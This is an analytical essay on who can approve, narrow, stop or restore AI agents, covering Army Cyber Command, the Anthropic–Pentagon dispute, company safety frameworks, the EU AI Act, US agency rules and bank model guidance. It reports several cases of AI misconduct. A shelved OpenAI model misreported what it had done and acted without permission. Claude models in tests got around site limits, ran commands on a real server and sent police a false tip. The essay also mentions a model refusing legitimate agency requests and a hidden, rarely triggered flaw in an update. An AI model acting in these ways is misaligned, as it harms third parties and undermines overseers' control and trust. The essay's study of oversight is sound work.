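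At US Army Cyber Command, staff watch AI agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides, task by task, whether an agent may work unsupervised. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) describes this arrangement, based on an October talk by the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank. Humans were still checking all of the agents' work then. Each team of agents reported daily to a human team, which retrained the agents when necessary (MeriTalk, 2026). No agent was allowed to accept risk on its own. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes Eubank as saying that no agent had strayed up to then, and that the command was asking how to reduce the guardrails step by step.

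Deciding by task is a sound way to widen an operating scope. It keeps the decision away from an enthusiastic user and makes narrowing easier, because the command can put a human back on one task without stopping the rest. The public accounts give much more detail on how an agent gains independence than on how it loses it. They do not explain what record the board requires or who can withdraw a task when the board is not in session. The people who check the work can correct and retrain an agent, but doing so does not revoke its permission to work alone.

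Daily checks may also cover less than they appear to. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days work that had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, checking the agent's work daily is like checking a new analyst's work about once every three months, which would not be close supervision.

Retraining reduces how much of an agent's record the board can rely on. If an agent completes 300 supervised runs of a task without a serious error, its error rate is probably below 1% by the rule of three. At 300 runs a day, that could still mean three serious errors a day with nobody checking. If staff retrained the agent after the first 250 runs, only the last 50 show how the current version behaves, and the bound rises to 6%. The board should therefore count only the runs since the last significant retraining, even though the agents that staff improve most often will then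 wait longer to run unsupervised.

Stopping agents quickly will matter more as they begin to act on what they find. Under Project Griffin, the Army wants agents that respond to attacks on its networks within limits set by human operators. It received 108 submissions and planned in October to make its first awards to two companies. An agent that disconnects the wrong computers could do damage long before the next daily check. Eubank told the same audience that the open question was whether people were ready to let an agent take action.

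The Air Force's procedure is a starting point for agents with this much independence, but its timings and default need to change. Suppose the three headquarters with resupply agents later let the agents release routine fuel plans without an officer, and one headquarters finds a serious fault.

| Step | Aircraft in 2015 | Resupply agents at three headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Within 24 hours, to the acquisition executive and the lead command | Within an hour, to the approving official and all three headquarters |
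| If nobody responds | Flying continues for several days | An officer goes back to releasing every fuel plan |
| Local choice | Each commander may ground their own aircraft | Each commander may suspend their own copy, or sign to keep it independent for up to 24 hours |
| Longer use with the fault | Acquisition executive accepts the risk and the user representative agrees | Approving official accepts the risk after seeing records from all three headquarters, and the commander agrees |

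The default can be stricter for agents because they can be restricted without being stopped completely, and the restriction takes little staff time. If each headquarters produces ten fuel plans a day and an officer needs ten minutes to read one, reading them all takes 100 minutes a day. Grounding an aircraft, by contrast, stops everything it does. A commander in the middle of an offensive may have no officer to spare, so the table allows a short exception that covers only that headquarters and carries the commander's signature.

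An administrator should impose the restriction by removing the agent's permission to send fuel orders. If the headquarters told its staff to check each plan first, the agent could still send an order while they were busy. Similarly, the Patriot battery could still fire automatically once its launchers were ready.

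## Control shared between supplier and military customer

A headquarters can stop its resupply agent by removing the agent's permissions. But a supplier provides the agent's AI model, and may be able to change it, withdraw it or train it to refuse some of the work. The supplier's options depend on where the model runs and who holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

### What each party can physically do

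The table compares three common arrangements and lists who is able to take each action. A contract may forbid some of these actions even where the technology allows them.

| Action | Model on the supplier's servers | Fixed copy on systems run by the force or its contractors | Weights that the force holds and can modify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | Supplier, through training or a live filter | Supplier, but only through training before delivery | Supplier, through training, until the force retrains the model |
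| Change the version | Supplier, perhaps overnight | Force, if the supplier offers a new version | Force |
| End access | Supplier, within minutes | Force, or the contractor that runs the system | Force |
| Freeze a copy | Supplier | Force and contractor | Force |
| Switch supplier | Force, after testing a replacement | Force, after testing a replacement | Force, after testing a replacement |

Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security users, belongs in the middle column. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement. After Anthropic provides the model to the department or a main contractor, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see what staff ask it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department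 and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. This account comes from an Anthropic executive, but the government offered no evidence against it.

A supplier without a live connection to the model still influences it, because any refusals the supplier trained into the model are part of the weights. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. A headquarters could have the same problem if its resupply agent refused to plan deliveries of explosives, so testers should look for refusals as well as bad plans.

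### From "any lawful use" to exclusion

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department's work permitted uses including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

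In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit every lawful use. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed staff to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

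Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

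Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for this ban.

Hours later OpenAI, a rival company, announced an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. The California order mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on, which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo. The order does not give the agreement's terms, so it does not show whether OpenAI kept any right to limit how the department uses its AI.

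Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the department's justification for the designation on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it and later stated that reorganisations had given the task to his office. Even so, he was judging whether Anthropic was a threat while trying to get better terms from it.

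### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Anthropic's conduct | Openly insisting on contract terms is not covert sabotage | Training restrictions into Claude is manipulation, whatever the motive |
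| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | The designation was unlawful | The exclusion stands |

The appeals court was interpreting the broader law, and the majority wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to prevent uses the department considered authorised. On free speech, they noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the department acted only when negotiations broke down. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces that part of the opinion.

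Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the ruling could apply to ordinary commercial powers, such as cutting off a customer who does not pay or updating software.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slower review of each system that used Claude. Although the dispute concerned only two uses, the department revoked Claude's use when it might have narrowed it. A review would have taken time and money, but the exclusion meant that staff had to replace Claude even in work to which neither side objected.

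The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. It does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request.

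### Elected government and the maker's knowledge

According to Fox News, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither of the disputed uses. The immediate disagreement was therefore about who should decide, and the department has a strong claim. The limits on what the armed forces may do are set by Congress and the president, whom voters can remove, unlike Anthropic's executives. A force with five suppliers, each with its own prohibitions, would also have to follow five sets of rules in addition to the law, and officers might have to work out during an operation which ones applied.

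Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic had sought an approval role in operational decisions. In a later declaration, he traced this claim to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition. If that account is accurate, the objection is serious, because a crew under attack cannot wait for a company to answer a call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

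The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic could not do this to a deployed copy of Claude Gov. The warning would be a good reason to avoid depending on a model that runs on the supplier's servers, because people can die if software stops during an operation. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March and left it out of another a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a subverted update.

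That possibility is harder to rule out, because an altered model that failed only in one rare kind of operation could easily pass 600 test runs. But the same is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The department can also reject an update and keep the version it has tested.

Anthropic bases its claim on what the maker of a model knows about it. In an email on 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended. A company may reasonably decline to sell a product for work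 it considers unsafe, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

But Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude, so it may not know whether a safeguard outside the model would catch a mistake. The company also objected to surveillance on grounds other than reliability, arguing that AI permits kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That argument would apply equally if Claude never made an error, so no test could settle it. A company is entitled to refuse work it thinks is wrong, but it cannot justify that refusal by pointing to the uncertainty left after testing.

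Anthropic thought Claude too unpredictable for certain uses, but that unpredictability could also support the department's case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic were reason enough to see a risk in buying Claude.

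### Limiting, stopping and warning

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The phrase lumps together three powers that a supplier can have separately: limiting use by contract in advance, stopping a running service, and warning of a newly found defect.

A contractual limit takes effect before an operation begins, so the force can plan around it or buy elsewhere. Residual uncertainty can justify such a limit when nobody has adequately tested a use that could kill people if it went wrong. The limit should then change as evidence arrives. For example, a contract could forbid the resupply agent's model from dispatching trucks without an officer's approval until it passes a test both sides have agreed on. If the supplier's objection is moral, the contract should make that clear, so the force does not pay for tests that could never remove the limit.

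Residual uncertainty gives a supplier a much weaker claim to stop a running service. The supplier's staff do not know which convoys are about to leave or which units are short of water. They would also lose little by halting a sound agent, so they would tend to act too early. A supplier might even cut off the service over an unpaid bill. The main exception is when an intruder takes over an account on the supplier's servers, because the supplier may be the only party able to act in time. Even then, it should block only that account and leave the others running if it can.

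The case for warning is the strongest. Suppose the supplier discovers that its model sometimes confuses day and month, so that the resupply agent reads a delivery due on 6 March as due on 3 June. If this affects one plan in 20,000, a headquarters that drafts 40 plans a day will see the error about once every 500 days. A supplier whose other customers run a million similar tasks a day could see it 50 times a day. Testing cannot find every fault before delivery, so whoever finds one later should have to tell the people who rely on the model. The warning leaves the decision with the headquarters, which can keep using the agent and have an officer check the dates.

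A government lawyer drew a similar line in court, saying the worry was that Anthropic would alter the software rather than merely raise concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Yet in his memo, Michael also held it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. He later explained that this referred to one executive's comment to a software vendor. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or objected to the task itself, and Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop it.

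A supplier that knows of this memo may hesitate to report a suspected fault while an operation is under way, when the report would be most useful. Seventeen former national security officials raised a related concern when they told the appeals court that its ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

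### Terms for a shared system

A duty to report defects should therefore come with protection for suppliers that report in good faith. The secretary's power to exclude a supplier comes from statute, so a promise in the contract may not be enough, and Congress would probably have to provide the protection. The duty also needs a deadline. For example, the resupply agent's supplier might have 24 hours to tell the approving official, and every headquarters that has a copy, which versions have the fault and what precautions would help, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

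The force should also send reports to the supplier, which cannot see the agent's work. The Senate committee's 2027 defence bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The repository could help suppliers repair their models if their staff with security clearances were allowed to read the relevant entries.

Notice periods protect the force when a supplier wants to retire a version for commercial reasons. The department gave its own staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which is a rough guide to how long a force needs to replace a model it depends on. A supplier should give at least that much notice. If the supplier finds a dangerous defect, it should instead report it at once and let the force decide whether to keep using the old version, because the agent would draft 7,200 plans in 180 days.

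A frozen copy of the model keeps the old test results relevant for longer. It also largely removes the fear of a hidden change, because the supplier can't alter a copy it can't reach. The agent as a whole still changes, however, because its notes continue to grow. The frozen model also keeps its old faults, including any weaknesses that attackers discover later, and each upgrade again raises the question of what the supplier has changed. Suppliers have reason to resist leaving copies with a former customer, since every extra copy is another chance for someone to steal the weights. A contract could address this by limiting how long the force may keep the copy and where the copy may run.

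The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* argues that the government must be able to stop a mission-critical AI system, freeze an approved version and return to an earlier one. It adds that the government should be able to continue essential operations if its relationship with the supplier fails. The right to stop is easy to defend because the supplier loses only some income. Rolling back works only if somebody has kept the earlier version and tested it with the databases and tools now in use.

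The right to continue is more contentious, since the supplier may have left because of how the force was using its model. A fair compromise would let the force continue for six months, but only with uses both sides had already agreed on. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, this right depends on the supplier keeping its promise. A force that cannot tolerate an interruption needs a working copy on systems it or a contractor controls.

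A second supplier reduces the harm from any withdrawal and gives each side less reason to threaten the other. But signing several contracts is not enough to ensure that a replacement is ready. Open's *The Claude War* reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In its complaint of March 2026, Anthropic still described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most advanced) on the department's classified systems. Although Hegseth had told the company that the department had many other suppliers, none was ready to take over immediately on those systems.

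Smaller contractors may find switching even harder. ACT (2026), a trade association, told the California court that its members lack the staff and money to replace their code or AI agents whenever a supplier falls out of favour with the government.

The headquarters could prepare a second model while the first is still working. The second model could draft four of the 40 daily plans for comparison only. If an officer spent ten minutes on each, grading them would take 40 minutes a day. After 150 days the headquarters would have 600 graded plans from the second model, as many as testers had from the first before fielding. The staff would also know which tools and instructions needed changing. The two models could still fail together, particularly if both relied on the same wrong stock figures.

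## Stopping powers in AI companies and civil institutions

Before a supplier's model can go into the resupply agent, the supplier has to decide it is safe enough to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing the most severe risks from their models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The frameworks are fairly clear about how a company approves a model, but much less clear about who could restrict it afterwards. European product rules, US rules for federal agencies and banking guidance deal more directly with systems already in use.

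### How the companies approve a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Company specialists assess the models' risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for its models can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree.

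The board and the trust must approve going ahead if the case for it depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. The extra approval is sensible because five companies could each use this argument to justify a release that none of them would make alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic can also use the reports to signal that it considers the risk across the industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Such a report would publicly record that the company had accepted a high risk.

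Outside reviewers can influence Anthropic's decisions but cannot veto them. Anthropic must commission a review if a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and its public version omits important information. The trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the executives may have acted long before the review appears.

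Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't name anyone who may restrict or withdraw a released model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could presumably do so, since they decide on deployment. The May 2025 version came closer to setting a trigger. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could introduce immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Under the current version, the company must either keep its safeguards in line with its published description or report the deviation, generally in a later Risk Report. A customer might therefore not learn of a weakened safeguard until several months after the change.

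OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership approve or reject the recommendation, while the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group also assesses the residual risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, reported in 2024 that the board committee can delay a launch. The committee can therefore stop a release, but OpenAI's summary of these roles covers deployment decisions and does not name anyone who could restrict a model later.

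OpenAI has been changing this structure. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on accepting risk, responding to incidents and allocating responsibility. It explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. That month OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A headquarters that uses an OpenAI model would need to ask which groups now do that work.

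Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets protocols for severe risks from highly capable models. Before general release, the company must make a safety case, an argument that it has reduced those risks to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the case. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, since it stays unreleased if nobody can make a convincing case. But ConductAtlas doesn't identify the body, its advisers or anyone who could overrule it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

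Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page describes protocols for detecting dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life. If these checks revealed a problem after release, someone would have to decide what to do about customers already using the model. The framework requires a safety case before release, but that requirement does not establish who would make this decision.

A headquarters could fill the gap through its contract with any of the three companies. The contract would name the company employee who can restrict the model, that employee's deputy, and the approving official they must inform.

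### Three decisions in 2026

The companies' frameworks each describe an orderly procedure. Three decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 give some idea of how stopping works in practice.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release **GPT-6.1 Astra**, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model did poorly in internal tests. It was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, says the company had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

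Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But the model was less prone to what the company calls laziness, and Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task gets difficult. A resupply agent would face the same trade-off. An agent that asks an officer about every missing stock figure saves little work, but one that finds its own way into a database to get the figure has left its operating scope.

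Jain explained the decision publicly, but Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* attributes it only to the company. Neither Mint nor CBS News mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether the formal procedure led to the decision. OpenAI set no terms for releasing the model later and said it would focus on making future models safer.

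OpenAI shelved the model before release, so it withheld approval rather than revoking it. The company gave up a launch close to its annual developer conference, where it had introduced new products in the past. But no customer depended on the model yet, and withdrawing it six months after release would have been much harder.

In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of the incidents to a misconfigured test environment that connected the models to the internet. Anthropic restricted internet access and widened its investigation. On 9 October it reported more unintended actions on real websites and extended the internet cutoff to all its internal evaluations.

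The new cases included running commands on a university's server and submitting real forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of them as persistence, in which Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September.

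The decision limited how Anthropic could test its models but let evaluations without live internet access continue. As with Waymo's first freeway restriction, the earlier limit had covered too little. In its public account, Anthropic attributes the decision to the company and names no individual decision-maker. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction is to last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

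This condition is better than a date, because it concerns the fault that caused the restriction. But the company has not published a measure of "reliable". Its new blocking tools stopped every reported case in staff tests, which was necessary, but those tests covered only behaviour that somebody had already found. A stricter test would use attempts devised by people who had not built the tools. By the rule of three, the tools would have to block 300 independent attempts without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of them get through. Anthropic would also need to show that it can find a failure much sooner than 72 days after it happens.

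**Anthropic's next model.** On 30 November Amodei, the chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions, and that no particular incident or concern had prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

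Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The news accounts do not describe what part the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust played in the three measures he announced. The company could adopt these measures even if its safety policy did not require them, since Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate.

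The essay *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only the company judges when the work is good enough. It adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. The author believes that Anthropic moved the training run, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The objection is therefore mainly about the terms for resuming the run. If Anthropic had published what it wanted to achieve by January, outsiders could at least compare the result with the plan.

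The three decisions are evidence that an AI company will sometimes accept a commercial cost without an order from a regulator. They are weak evidence about the gap in the frameworks, because none of them involved withdrawing a model that customers were already using. In each case, the company that stopped would also decide whether to resume.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides the power to stop a system among its provider, its deployer and national market surveillance authorities. The provider develops the system and supplies it under its own name, the deployer is the organisation that uses it, and the authorities enforce the rules. The main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and setting priorities for emergency services.

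Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls, and dispatchers notice that it ranks strokes too low. Each party then has a different job:

- **The ambulance service** must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the authority without undue delay.
- **The provider** must act immediately if it has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements. Depending on the fault, it must correct the system, disable it, withdraw it or recall it. To withdraw a system under the Act is to stop supplying it to new customers, while a recall also takes it away from customers who already have it or puts it out of service.
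- **The authority** can investigate and order the provider to take any of these steps by a deadline. If the provider fails to comply, the authority can itself restrict or prohibit the system in its country.

This division suits what each party knows. The dispatchers see the bad rankings first, and the ambulance service can suspend the system without the provider's permission. Only the provider can repair the system for every customer, and if it refuses, only the authority can compel it to. The authority may also act against a system that meets all the Act's requirements but still presents a risk, so a provider can't defend a dangerous system simply by producing a clean assessment.

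The duty to suspend matters because a provider can normally take up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the authority, or 10 days if somebody has died.

The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them, for instance with a stop button, and requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. But it leaves deployers to settle practical questions, such as who in an ambulance service takes the system out of use overnight and who decides that dispatchers may use it again.

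Approval is less independent than enforcement. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, although some biometric systems and many regulated products must be assessed by an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start do not, even if the system keeps learning. The FDA can similarly approve changes to medical software in advance.

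The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the general-purpose duties, including the power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin the same day, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under that timetable, the ambulance service has no duty under the Act to suspend its system before December 2027. The agreement needed formal adoption, so an organisation should check the dates in the current legal text.

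The Act excludes AI systems that public or private organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European headquarters could therefore use the resupply agent without following any of these rules. But the exclusion ends if somebody uses the system for a civil purpose, even temporarily. If the army lent its agent to a relief agency after a flood, the Act could apply to that work, although the agent would not necessarily count as high-risk.

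### US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the US president's staff, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. An AI system is high-impact if an agency relies on its output as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system that determines who receives a disability benefit would be one example. The agency must:

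- test the system before using it, in conditions that resemble its real use
- assess its likely effects, have someone who did not develop it review the assessment, and record who accepts the risk
- monitor its performance and any harm it does
- train the people who operate it
- keep human oversight and a suitable fail-safe
- give people a way to appeal against its decisions
- consult users and the public

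An agency that can't meet these requirements must safely discontinue the system. This rule works much like an approval that expires by default. To shut down safely, a benefits office that switches off its system on a Friday needs staff who can decide claims without it, because it still has to pay people on Monday.

The main exception is that the agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after determining in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Suppose a disaster agency has a new system for finding survivors in aerial photographs, and a full test would take three weeks. After an earthquake, the officer could reasonably decide that more people would die from waiting than from skipping part of the test.

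The chief AI officer must track waivers, report them to OMB, and reconsider a waiver if circumstances change significantly. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time. Revocation does not directly end the system's use, but the agency must then meet the requirement or stop using the system. The officer is therefore responsible for the gap in testing and can act to close it. The programme manager who accepts a Medium risk in a US weapon programme may lack that power.

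The memo also makes chief AI officers responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, so their incentives are mixed. An officer who has spent a year persuading staff to adopt a system may be slow to revoke its waiver. Reports to OMB provide some protection, but only if somebody there reads them critically. The memo places the duty to discontinue on the agency, so each agency has to choose the official who gives the order.

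The memo does not apply to national security systems, and the resupply agent is close to the boundary. US law includes systems that are critical to the direct fulfilment of military missions in this category, but excludes those for routine administrative and business uses, including logistics. An unclassified agent that orders office supplies for a base at home would probably fall under OMB's rules if it were high-impact, which is unlikely. An agent that plans ammunition for a battalion in combat is more dangerous, but it would almost certainly be a national security system and therefore exempt from those rules.

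### Bank models

Banks have long used statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank supervisors, published SR 11-7, guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or that people misuse it. The guidance separated three kinds of work.

Each model had an owner in the part of the bank that used it, who was responsible for its use and performance. Validators examined the model's theory, data and results. They were not supposed to have built or used the model, or to have a stake in whether it passed. Risk control staff had the authority to restrict a model's use and to check that the business kept to the restrictions. They could also allow temporary use before validation was complete, but with a deadline and limits.

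For example, suppose a bank's lending model predicts that 2% of 1,000 borrowers will default, which is 20 people, and 35 do. If defaults are independent, 35 is more than three standard deviations above the prediction. The model may be faulty, or a recession may have caused many borrowers to default together. While the validators look for the cause, risk control staff can limit the model to small loans so that the bank can continue to lend. They do not need the model's owner to agree that it is faulty.

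The guidance called this idea "effective challenge", meaning that people who criticise a model need the knowledge to find its faults, incentives to look for them, and enough influence to get it changed. Independence alone would not be enough, because a junior validator may see a fault and still fail to persuade the head of a profitable lending business.

Banks were also told to study overrides, cases in which staff reject or alter what a model recommends. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, can mean the model needs rebuilding. For the resupply agent, overrides would include officers' changes to the drafts as well as rejections.

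The bank rules were more specific than most about what should happen after a bad finding. If validation revealed significant problems, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under tight constraints, until staff had fixed the problems. If nobody could fix them, the bank was to reject the model. Banks were to review every model at least once a year, and internal auditors were to check whether the whole arrangement worked.

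In April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2, which gives banks more room to fit their model risk management to the risk. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The banking rules are a useful model for a headquarters, but they don't show that validators can assess an agent with a memory. A bank can compare a credit model's numerical prediction with what borrowers later did, but nobody can check a resupply plan that simply, because a unit with a poor plan may still avoid a shortage through luck or because its own staff found more fuel.

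### The regimes compared

The table's entries for the companies reflect their descriptions of their safety frameworks, and the bank entries reflect the fuller 2011 guidance.

| Regime | Who approves | Who narrows | Who revokes | Who restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk is a major argument | Nobody named for a released model | Nobody named | Nobody named |
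| OpenAI | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; a board committee can delay a launch | Nobody named in the summary of roles | Nobody named in the summary of roles | Nobody named in the summary of roles |
| Google DeepMind | An unspecified corporate governance body | Not specified in the release procedure | Not specified in the release procedure | Not specified in the release procedure |
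| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider; an outside body for some systems | Provider or authority; the deployer suspends its own use | Provider by withdrawal or recall; the authority can order either | Provider corrects the system; no named person decides that a deployer may resume |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | The agency, with a recorded risk acceptance; the chief AI officer grants waivers | The agency | The agency must discontinue a system that does not comply; the chief AI officer revokes waivers | The agency, once the system complies |
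| US banks, 2011 guidance | The bank, after independent validation | Risk control staff | The bank, which must reject a model that staff cannot fix | The bank, after staff have resolved the deficiencies |

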